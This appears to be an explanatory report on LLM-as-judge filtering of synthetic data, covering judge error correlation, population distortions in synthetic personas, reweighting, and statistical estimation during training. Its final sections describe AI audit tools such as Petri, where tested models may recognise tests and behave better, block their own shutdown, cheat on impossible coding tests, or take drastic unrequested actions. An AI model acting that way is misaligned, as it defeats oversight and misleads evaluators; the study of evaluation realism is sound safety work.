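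In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked whether language models could do this checking. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. They called a label *unsupported* if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which was true of 19 English pairs and 112 French ones.

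Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked the pairs in two ways. In the forced-choice version, the model chose the sentence it judged better, and the pair was flagged if that was not the intended one. In the rating version, the model scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the pair was flagged if the intended sentence did not score higher. A majority vote of the three models' forced choices served as a seventh validator. Tang and Qu compared all seven with panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's answers as the standard.

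| Validator | English: agreement with majority | English: unsupported labels caught | French: agreement with majority | French: unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 91.3% | 50% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 92.9% | 49% |
| Models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 90.3–91.4% | 38–46% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% | 91.7% | 39% |
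| Models, ratings | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 73.5–79.0% | 68–75% |

On the English pairs, the forced-choice models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but caught less than half as many unsupported labels as one person did. They reached this agreement by rarely flagging pairs. The three-model vote flagged 1.7% of them, although 5.5% had unsupported labels. For example, none of the seven validators flagged the pair "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", although half of the people rejected its intended answer.

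Ratings caught more of the unsupported labels but also flagged many good pairs. No validator matched three people in either language on a score that combines the share of unsupported labels caught with the share of flags that were right. Six of the seven validators scored below one person on the English data. But the English data had only 19 unsupported labels, so the gap there between the best validator and three people could be due to chance.

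#### Why filtering flatters the tested models

Tang and Qu then gave the tests to ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They had chosen Gemini's ratings in advance as the main filter. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs the filter flagged than on pairs it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). They also scored lower on flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of tested model and validator.

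Deleting the flagged pairs therefore raises the models' scores without making the models any better. The size of the rise follows from simple arithmetic:

rise in score = share of items removed × (accuracy on kept items − accuracy on removed items)

If a filter removes a quarter of the items and models score 20 points lower on those than on the rest, the average score rises by 5 points. In the experiment, removing the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. On the French data, the filter removed 426 pairs, but only 85 of them had unsupported labels, and it kept 27 of the 112 pairs that people would have removed. Every tested model scored higher on the French data filtered this way than on the version filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. In English, the average score was the same on both versions, and the models' ranking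 hardly changed between versions in either language.

A simpler explanation, that anyone's flags pick out difficult pairs, is partly right. Tested models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that one person had flagged, but the gap was larger for all seven validators. Only the forced-choice models and their majority vote had larger gaps than a panel of three people, and one of those four differences could be due to chance.

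Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, with every prompt and filter fixed beforehand. The flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and removing them raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The comparison with one person gave weaker evidence than in the original experiment, since the difference was clear for only one of the seven validators. The Dutch versions filtered by the model and by people had nearly identical average scores.

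Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text. In one French pair about a painter's materials, 92% of native speakers preferred the intended word, but all seven validators flagged the pair and only two of the ten tested models got it right. The study does not establish why the errors coincide.

An unsupported label may still be correct. People may reject it because they speak a different dialect, because acceptability is a matter of degree, or because of how the question was worded. Counting every unsupported label as an error would repeat the judge's mistake of treating unusual cases as impossible.

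A planner who uses synthetic residents to test a journey-planning assistant faces the same risk. If the judge and the assistant both get the case of an 81-year-old lawyer who takes four grandchildren to school wrong, the judge may remove the record that would have exposed the assistant's mistake.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Adding judges helps recover these records only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 30% of plausible records from three-generation households. If their errors are independent, a majority vote rejects 22% of the records, and keeping every record that at least one judge accepts lowers the rejection rate to 2.7%. If the judges all reject the same records, both rules still reject 30%.

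Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the standard. Kohli calculated how strongly each two models' errors were correlated and converted the average correlation, r, into a number of independent votes:

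effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. This value approaches 1/r as k grows, so a panel with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 votes, however many judges it had. A planner's panel of three would be worth 1.7.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Finding the best judge and checking whether a panel works both require human labels.

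All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between those from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason first lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

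People disagreed on many of the items, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. However, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models was still worth only 2.67 votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets, so a few human labels add information that a tenth model probably won't.

When one language model both writes and judges the records, agreement is even weaker evidence that the records are accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce answers and then check them. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

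### Errors that no single record shows

The judge evaluates each record separately, so it can't detect wrong frequencies, missing groups or false correlations in a dataset. Even a perfect judge would accept 100% of any dataset made only of plausible records, whatever their proportions, including a million copies of the same record of a 34-year-old nurse.

All three occur in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of one million artificial Korean adults that the chip maker NVIDIA released in 2026. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026), the personas' ages, sexes and provinces closely match official totals. But the share with a bachelor's degree is 7.1 points too high, and in every province some ages between 90 and 97 have no men at all, while there are too many men aged 99. Combinations of attributes can be much further off:

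| | Personas | Reference figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Women among clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Young men on active military service | 1.1% (ages 19–25) | 26–29% (ages 19–22) |

A woman who operates a crane is plausible, and so is a 21-year-old man who isn't a soldier, but the personas include the wrong number of each. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the program lets sex, education and field of study affect a person's occupation separately, without interactions, which explains part of the error. Some of the reference figures are also approximate. The graduate figure, for example, comes from a 2018 survey of recent graduates, although restricting the personas to ages 23 to 26 did not shrink the gap for education.

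*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that artificial survey respondents gave answers more strongly correlated and less varied than real people's. A researcher who used those answers to plan a study would expect too large an effect and recruit too few people.

Small tendencies can add up when a language model fills in many details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with people drawn from US census data, had models add more and more attributes, and then asked models how each person would vote. The more the models had written, the further the simulated results moved from the real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election using the most freely written personas, the Democrats won every state. A Democratic voter in any state is plausible, so a judge checking one persona at a time would have no basis for rejecting it.

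#### Showing the judge a whole table

A judge given several records at once may still not consider the population. When Slokom and colleagues asked models to classify twenty-row tables as real or synthetic, Gemini usually based its verdict on a contradiction within a record, such as an education level with the wrong code or a "Never-married" person listed as a "Husband". The second contradiction appeared in 4.5% of one generator's records. Two human annotators noticed the same kinds of fault.

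Adding summary statistics for the whole dataset didn't help. On the census data stored as number codes, Gemini recognised every synthetic table without the statistics, but when given them it missed every table from one generator and three quarters of those from another. Each condition had only about ten tables, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Twenty records are too few to check a group's share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the population will be absent from 12% of random twenty-row tables, and one that makes up 7.6% will be absent from 21%, so it is hard to distinguish the two shares from one table. Ordinary code can count the group in all million records with very little compute, but the planner needs a reliable figure to compare the count with.

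### Remedies and their costs

The planner can calculate acceptance rates by group from the existing verdicts. A low rate for one group doesn't prove that the judge is unfair, because the sampler may make more mistakes for that group. If half of the children's records are implausible, the judge should reject half of them.

As with annotators, almost any rejection of a real survey record is a mistake, so testing the judge on these records is a cheap way to tell the two explanations apart. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, testing 1,000 real records from each of ten groups costs $10 and measures each group's TPR to within about three percentage points. Privacy rules may forbid sending the records to an outside company, in which case the judge has to run on the planner's own computers. The test also can't cover kinds of people the survey missed, so human annotators have to label the sampler's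 records for those. Three annotators need two and a half hours to label 100 records, and a TPR of 70% based on 100 plausible records is uncertain by nine points either way.

**Review of rejected records.** Tang and Qu advise sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them. Suppose the sampler makes 20,000 records, of which 16,000 are plausible, and the judge has the acceptance rates from the household example and an FPR of 0.30. It rejects 4,000 records:

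| | Plausible records | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three-generation households | 1,600 | 480 |
| Other households | 14,400 | 720 |

Of the judge's 4,000 rejections, 2,800 are correct and 1,200 are of plausible records. One person spending half a minute per record would need 33 hours to review them all and recover the plausible ones.

Reviewing a random tenth of the rejected records takes a little over three hours. The reviewer would find about 48 plausible records from three-generation households and 72 from others. If each recovered record counts ten times in training, the share from three-generation households returns to 10% on average, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. But the sample can miss rare types. A type with three rejected records has a 73% chance of having none in the sample.

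**Quotas.** The planner can set a quota for each group and keep generating records until the judge has accepted that many. Getting 1,000 accepted records from three-generation households requires judging about 1,430 plausible candidates instead of 1,050, which costs less than 40 cents more. The group's composition can still be wrong. If the judge rejects only households with a widowed grandparent, other three-generation households will fill the quota.

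A developer can also fix the shares before generation starts. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes personas with about 200 attributes each. The program draws values for attributes such as age, gender, occupation and location from predefined tables, because language models tend to default to the majority culture. The language model then fills in the rest.

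The DeepPersona paper compares simulated answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with real answers from six countries. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The average gap was 0.32 for DeepPersona and 0.57 for a model that received only a cultural prompt. The methods differ in many other ways, so the tables may account for little of this improvement. A gap of 0.32 is still large. It means that, at some point on the answer scale, the simulated share of people at or below that point is off by 32 percentage points.

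**Reweighting.** Instead of changing the records, the planner can give each one a weight:

weight = group's share in official figures / group's share in the data

If three-generation households make up 7.6% of the data and 10% of the city, their records get a weight of 1.32 and the others get 0.97. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to n / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the reduction is under 1%. If the group made up just 0.1% of the data, its weight would be 100, and a million records would have an effective sample size of about 93,000.

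Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, reweighted the Korean personas by sex, age group and province, which together define 204 cells. Before weighting, the share of any group made up of these cells differed from the April 2026 population register by at most 1.81 percentage points. Weighting each cell separately removed the difference and reduced the effective sample size by only 0.2%.

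Official statistics often give only separate totals for each attribute. Song and Hong therefore also tried *raking*, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then age, then province, and repeats until all three fit. This left a difference of up to 0.73 points. Raking keeps the associations already in the data, so it can't correct a false correlation such as the one between sex and occupation. The planner needs official figures for sex and occupation combined to correct that.

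Weighting corrects only the attributes it is based on, even when the weights are exact. After weighting by sex, age and province, far too few young men in the Korean data are soldiers. If 27% of young men should be soldiers and 1.1% are, correcting this by weighting would mean counting each simulated soldier about 25 times. A thousand young men would then provide roughly as much information as 140, so it makes more sense to generate more soldiers.

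Reweighting cannot restore a group that has no records, and broad categories can hide these gaps. Song and Hong found no empty cells because their oldest group was everyone aged 70 and over, whereas Bae looked at single years of age and found gaps among men in their nineties.

The official figures also need checking. The Korean register changed by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026, about twice the personas' distance from the January 2025 figures. The register also leaves out foreign residents, so a planner who weights to it has no target for them. The 2024 census counted 1.9 million adult foreign residents.

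## Measuring the generator's output while training continues

Training changes the records that the judge sees, so the TPR and FPR measured before training soon go out of date. This happens even if the judge stays the same. In the earlier made-up example, the judge always accepted some implausible records and usually rejected the others. Filtering removes the mistakes that the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses, so its error rates on each new batch get worse:

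| Records from | Plausible | TPR | FPR | J | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sampler | 60% | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 69% |
| Round 1 | 82.6% | 97% | 48% | 0.49 | 89% |
| Round 2 | 90.6% | 99% | 76% | 0.22 | 97% |
| Round 3 | 92.6% | 99% | 93% | 0.06 | 99% |

By round 3 the judge accepts nearly everything, and its verdicts say almost nothing about which records are plausible.

### How much a judge's accuracy can change

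In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The TPR rose only slightly with stronger generators.

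This seems to be because weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves or getting a sum wrong. Strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which gives a judge less to notice. The judge and the stronger generator in this example are both Qwen models, so shared blind spots may explain some of the drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

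The TPR depended more on problem difficulty. Judges tended to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems they more often got it wrong and rejected a correct solution. A plausibility judge could have similar trouble with unusual households, and its TPR would then change whenever training made those households more or less common.

Zhou and colleagues compared different generators, not one generator at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that there is little direct evidence on how a checker's error rates change during training. The closest evidence is the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their weak judge agreed with the reference panel on 82.9% of criteria before training, but the panel rejected a growing share of the judge's new credits as training continued. That share rose by about as much when they trained larger models (14 and 32 billion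 parameters). The strong judge showed no such trend, so a decline isn't inevitable, but the planner has to measure to rule it out.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

The judge's acceptance rate, q, is easy to track because every round produces thousands of verdicts. It depends on the plausible share, g, through the equation from the judge's first test, q = g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR. Solving for g gives

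g = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of the sampler's records and has a TPR of 0.95. If its FPR is 0.32, the plausible share is 0.60/0.63, or 95%. If its FPR is 0.83, the share is 0.09/0.12, or 75%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the planner can't use it to determine which FPR applies. These two FPRs come from the mathematics experiment, and a plausibility judge's may not vary as much.

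Using old error rates can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose 85% of the original sampler's records were plausible and the judge's false positive rate (FPR) was 0.32, so the judge accepted 86% of them. After training, the plausible share has fallen to 75%, but the FPR has risen to 0.83, so the judge accepts 92%. A planner who still used the old FPR would report that the plausible share had risen to 95%.

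Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

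A low J causes trouble even when the error rates are up to date. An error of one point in the acceptance rate changes the estimate by 1/J points, which is 1.6 points when J is 0.63 and 8.3 when J is 0.12. Errors in the TPR matter too. In the earlier test with 190 plausible records, the interval for the TPR ran from 91% to 97%:

| FPR | Estimate if TPR is 0.91 | Estimate if TPR is 0.95 | Estimate if TPR is 0.97 |
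|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 102% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.83 | 113% | 75% | 64% |

An estimate above 100% can't be correct, so it is a sign that at least one of the rates is wrong. When J is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate standard error of the corrected share:

√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − g)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / J

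Here n is the number of verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of implausible and plausible records that people have labelled. Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term, so after a few thousand, the number of human labels limits the estimate's precision.

Those same labels often give a better answer without the judge. If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, the condition Lee and colleagues derive implies that the correction beats counting a random sample of human labels only when J is above 0.71, even in the best case, where half of the records are plausible. When 95% are plausible, J has to be above 0.92. None of the seven judges they tried on human votes between chatbots was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

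The correction's main advantage is that it still works if the plausible share changes while the error rates stay the same, so a planner could reuse old labels. During training, however, the error rates will probably change too.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people label some of the current sampler's records, the planner can skip the error rates and measure directly how far the judge's total is off. This is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI):

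estimate = judge's acceptance rate on the whole batch − (judge's acceptance rate on the labelled sample − people's acceptance rate on the same sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of a batch of 20,000 records. People label a random 400 of them and accept 292 (73%), while the judge accepts 360 (90%) of the same 400. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 17 points too high, so the estimate for the batch is 92 − 17 = 75%. This is two points higher than the estimate from the human labels alone, because the judge accepted a smaller share of the sample than of the whole batch, a hint that the sample was slightly worse than average.

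If the judge is poor, that hint is weak, and following it completely adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives it a weight, λ:

estimate = people's acceptance rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the batch − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. When there are many more verdicts than human labels, the best λ is the covariance between the verdicts and the labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. For the judge with an FPR of 0.83, this is about 0.3, which makes the estimate 73.6%.

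Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated from their formulas for 400 random human labels, 20,000 further verdicts and a TPR of 0.95.

| Method | FPR 0.32, 95% plausible | FPR 0.83, 75% plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Corrected acceptance rate | 1.9 | 11.2 |
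| PPI | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Only PPI++ beats the human labels. In the first column its benefit is equivalent to having about 525 labels instead of 400, and in the second to having 415. The gain depends on the correlation between verdicts and human labels:

correlation = J × √( g(1 − g) ) / √( q(1 − q) )

Random errors weaken the training signal in GRPO by this same factor, which is 0.49 in the first column and 0.19 in the second.

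The paper also tested these methods on real human votes comparing chatbots, using about 40 to 50 human labels at a time and judges with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the corrected rate. The usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide for that many human labels alone, so the judges' verdicts probably added nothing.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, explain why PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone, although earlier theory suggested that it never would. The planner has to estimate λ from the same small set of labels. Even if the verdicts are worthless, the estimated λ is rarely exactly zero, so some of their noise gets into the result. For normally distributed data with unlimited verdicts, PPI++ helps only if

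correlation > 1 / √(n − 2)

where n is now the number of human labels. A safer version of the method estimates λ on half of the labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. It needs a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Human labels | Correlation needed | Correlation needed with halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

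Yes-or-no labels follow a more complicated formula, so these thresholds are a rule of thumb. They suggest that a judge with a correlation of 0.19 would improve the estimate slightly with 400 labels, but the safer version would make it worse with 50. A planner estimating the plausible share of a small group should probably use only the human labels.

Skipping the split into halves also makes the intervals too narrow. On protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Intervals from the safer version and from the human labels alone both contained it more often.

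### A schedule for the planner

The planner can run inexpensive checks often and have people label records less often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their training judge with the reference panel every 25 updates, always on the same 300 prompts, so that a change in the prompts couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model. For a run of 1,000 updates, a reasonable plan is for a second judge to check new records every 25 updates and for people to label some every 100. The experiments on added biases suggest that waiting much longer is risky, since an exploit could spread widely within 100 steps. A planner who refits the sampler instead can do both checks after each round.

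Each human audit starts with 10,000 new records from the current sampler. Both judges label all of them, which costs about $20. The planner then divides the records into three piles and spends a fixed budget of 400 human labels like this:

| | Both judges accept | Only the training judge accepts | Training judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 8,600 | 600 | 800 |
| Human labels | 200 | 100 | 100 |
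| Weight of each label | 43 | 6 | 8 |
| Implausible records found | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated implausible records | 86 | 120 | 320 |

The estimated plausible share is 94.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. A random sample would need about 900 labels to be as precise. The false positive rate is 206/526, or 39%, with a standard error of about 8 points. An equal split between accepted and rejected records would give a standard error of 11 points.

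The pile that both judges accept gets half of the labels because it is large and because judges tend to miss the same mistakes. Weighting the piles by size already uses the information in the verdicts, so PPI++ is unnecessary.

Three annotators need ten hours for each audit, or 100 hours for ten audits. If that is too much, running fewer audits is better than making them all smaller, because small audits rarely give a clear result. The audits at the start and end are the most important to keep.

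#### What to keep out of training

To reuse an audit's records as a test, the planner must keep them out of the sampler's and critic's training data and out of the examples in the judge's prompt. But people will find mistakes during the audit that would help improve the prompt. The planner can divide each audit at random beforehand, using half to improve the judge and keeping the other half only for measurement. The two halves together still give the plausible share at the time of the audit.

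The planner should also set aside a few hundred labelled records from before training and have the judge label them again at every audit. If the verdicts on these records change noticeably, the judge has changed, perhaps because the provider has updated the model. If the verdicts stay the same while the error rates on new records rise, the sampler has changed.

#### What to plot

The most useful chart shows the judge's acceptance rate and the human estimate of the share of outputs that are plausible on the same axes, with intervals around the human estimate. A widening gap between the lines is the main sign that the generator is exploiting the judge. The acceptance rate alone can't show when to stop training, because it can keep rising after quality has peaked.

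A second chart can show the TPR and FPR, and a third can show the share of accepted records that the second judge rejects. The planner should also plot each important group's share of the output. Otherwise, a judge that rejects three-generation households could make the first chart look better while the population gets worse.

#### When to act

A sudden change in the results of the automated checks is a reason to run an extra audit. With 10,000 records per check, the second judge's rejection rate rarely changes by a full percentage point by chance, so a rise of that size justifies ten hours of labelling. The planner should also collect more labels when an interval is too wide to support a decision.

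The latest error rates show whether another round with the same judge is worthwhile. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.32, one round of filtering triples the odds of a plausible record. With an FPR of 0.83, it raises the plausible share only from 75% to 77%, and errors from refitting the sampler could easily cancel that gain.

At that point the planner should read the wrongly accepted records. If they share a feature, a change to the prompt may be enough. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to look for such features statistically and adjust for them. For yes-or-no labels, their model is

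log-odds that people accept = a + ( judge's log-odds of accepting − γ × feature ) / β

A small set of human labels determines a, β and γ. If γ is clearly above zero for records of working children, for example, the judge is more lenient towards those records than people are, and the formula lowers their scores. The formula needs the judge's probability of answering yes, which the planner can estimate by repeating the question. The method can't correct for features left out of the formula.

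If neither remedy works, the planner needs a different judge. The new judge can label the stored records, so people don't have to relabel anything. The planner should use the half of the latest audit reserved for improvements to choose the judge, and the other half to measure it.

Training should stop when the human estimate stops rising. The difference between two audits has a standard error of about one point, so a gain of less than two points could be due to chance. If two audits in a row show no clear gain, further rounds are probably reducing variety without raising the estimate. If the estimate clearly falls, or an important group's share drops below a limit set in advance, the planner should go back to an earlier version.

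The version with the best audit result is likely to have benefited most from chance. Among ten equally good versions, the one with the highest score will look about 1.1 points better than it is. The final figure should therefore come from new human labels on new records from the chosen version.

### What to report

The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a reporting protocol for studies of imperfect checkers, and Fiedler gives a checklist for estimates based on a judge's verdicts. Combined and adapted to plausibility, they suggest that a report on such a system should state:

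- The judge's model, version and full prompt, the number of records in each request, and the share of missing or unreadable verdicts.
- The TPR, FPR and J, with intervals, on the generator's own output at the start and end of training. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends giving both error rates for each question in the prompt as well, and warns that statistics calculated without human labels do not describe the judge.
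- Whether the intervals allow for related records. If 400 records come from 50 prompts and errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 90 independent records.
- How many people labelled each record, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed, and how they settled disputes.
- Whether the plausible share is a raw acceptance rate or a corrected estimate. For a corrected estimate, the report should name the method and say which version of the generator produced the labelled records.
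- The human estimate beside the acceptance rate throughout training, for both the best version and the last one, and the number of separate training runs.
- The judge's acceptance rate for each important group, and the group's share of the output before and after training.
- The results of a deliberate search for implausible records that the judge accepts.
- The result of training the same generator on random verdicts, which shows how much of the improvement came from the judge.
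- Where other researchers can find the code, the verdicts and, if privacy rules allow, the labelled records.

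## An example: making test conversations for AI audits realistic

Developers who test language models for misbehaviour also need plausible synthetic conversations. If a test conversation is implausible, the model may recognise it as a test and behave better than it would with real users.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates such conversations. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation to create, such as an AI agent learning that a newer model will replace it. One language model, the *auditor*, plays the user and invents everything else the tested model sees, including the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and the results of any tools. The tested model, or *target*, replies as it normally would, and a third model scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Researchers call each conversation an audit,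 which is different from the planner's human audits of the sampler. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri.

The auditor corresponds to the generator, and each message or tool result it writes is an item. The judge assesses whether the target could tell that it was being tested, which is a stricter standard than plausibility. For example, a customer named John Doe who works at Acme Corp could exist, but the names would reveal the test.

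### The realism classifier

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism classifier, a prompted language model that reads each of the auditor's turns before the target does. If a turn looks too implausible, the classifier flags it and asks the auditor to rewrite it, so the target never sees the original. The auditor isn't trained on these verdicts, which are used to filter its turns.

According to Meridian Labs' *Approvals*, part of the documentation for the current version, the classifier scores each proposed turn from 0 to 1 based on the turn itself, the conversation so far, the target's tools and the seed instruction. A turn passes if it scores at least 0.6. Otherwise, the auditor receives an explanation of what made the turn look like a test and tries again. Typical signs are placeholder names, suspiciously round numbers, and documents that lack the clutter of real ones. The filter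 is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion that comes from the task, such as an agent with unusual authority, from suspicion that comes from the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other. The classifier should flag only the flaws in the environment, because a test of how a model uses unusual authority has to include the authority, and a real task of the same kind would probably make the model suspicious too. This distinction is as hard to make as the one between rare and implausible residents, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

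Anthropic tested the classifier and a set of manually improved seed instructions on ten target models. On Claude models, the classifier alone cut the rate at which targets said they were in a test by a median of 37.2%. The new seeds alone cut it by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less conspicuous, and some targets missed them. Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour may therefore come from a weaker test.

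### The realism win rate

A target can recognise a test without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measure whether a judge can tell an audit from a real conversation. The judge reads one of each, knowing that one is a test, and ranks them by realism. It repeats this with N different real transcripts:

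realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real conversation / N

At a win rate of 0%, the judge always identifies the audit, and at 50% it can't tell the difference. A judge that guessed at random would also produce 50%, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the audits are realistic unless the same judge can identify less realistic ones.

Kissane and colleagues' main experiment used five seeds about faulty programs. The target had to make a program pass its tests without editing them, but one of the tests was impossible to pass honestly. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Over 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, called the audit "too clean" much less often. The researchers used the judge's verdicts only to measure the result and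 never gave them to the auditor. The target's cheating rate did not change significantly, so it isn't clear that the extra realism affected what the audits found.

The same library had almost no effect in a scenario where the target could block its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the library then raised it to 19.3%.

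The judge caused part of the problem. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other, it tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did this less. The win rate can therefore penalise conversations that are rare but real, just as a judge comparing two residents favours the more typical one.

### Realistic prompts in unrealistic audits

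A generator trained on real messages can write single messages that fool a judge. Researchers fine-tuned two models to write a user's opening message from a short description, one on 200,000 messages and the other on 20,000, all from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A third model, Llama 3.1 405B, was given many examples in its prompt instead of extra training. A judge found all three models' messages much harder to tell from real ones than messages by Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary assistant. Here too, the researchers used the judge's verdicts only to evaluate the generators, not to train them.

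The researchers then let the auditor call the third model in 50 audits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The win rate of the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the point where the judge can't tell the difference, but the win rate of whole audits did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%. It still often cited the harmful subject and the neat storyline, since real people in a crisis seldom describe it in such good order. Realistic messages can still form an unrealistic conversation, much as a dataset of plausible residents can have the wrong mix of people.

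The same researchers also tried to train a generator on a realism signal. They rewarded a small model when a second model, trained alongside it, classified its message as written by a real user. Training was unstable and never converged. They gave up quickly, partly because unrealistic single messages no longer seemed to be the main problem. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea.

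### Critique and selection

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use a judge to improve each turn while the auditor is writing it. In their main setting, every turn goes through these steps:

1. The auditor drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the target explains what would make a version look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites it.
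3. Another copy of the target compares the rewrite with the best version so far and keeps the more convincing one. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice for each draft.
4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, and the winner goes to the target.

One turn therefore takes 12 versions and 11 comparisons. The verdicts select among the versions but don't train the auditor, and the auditor doesn't keep the critiques for its next turn.

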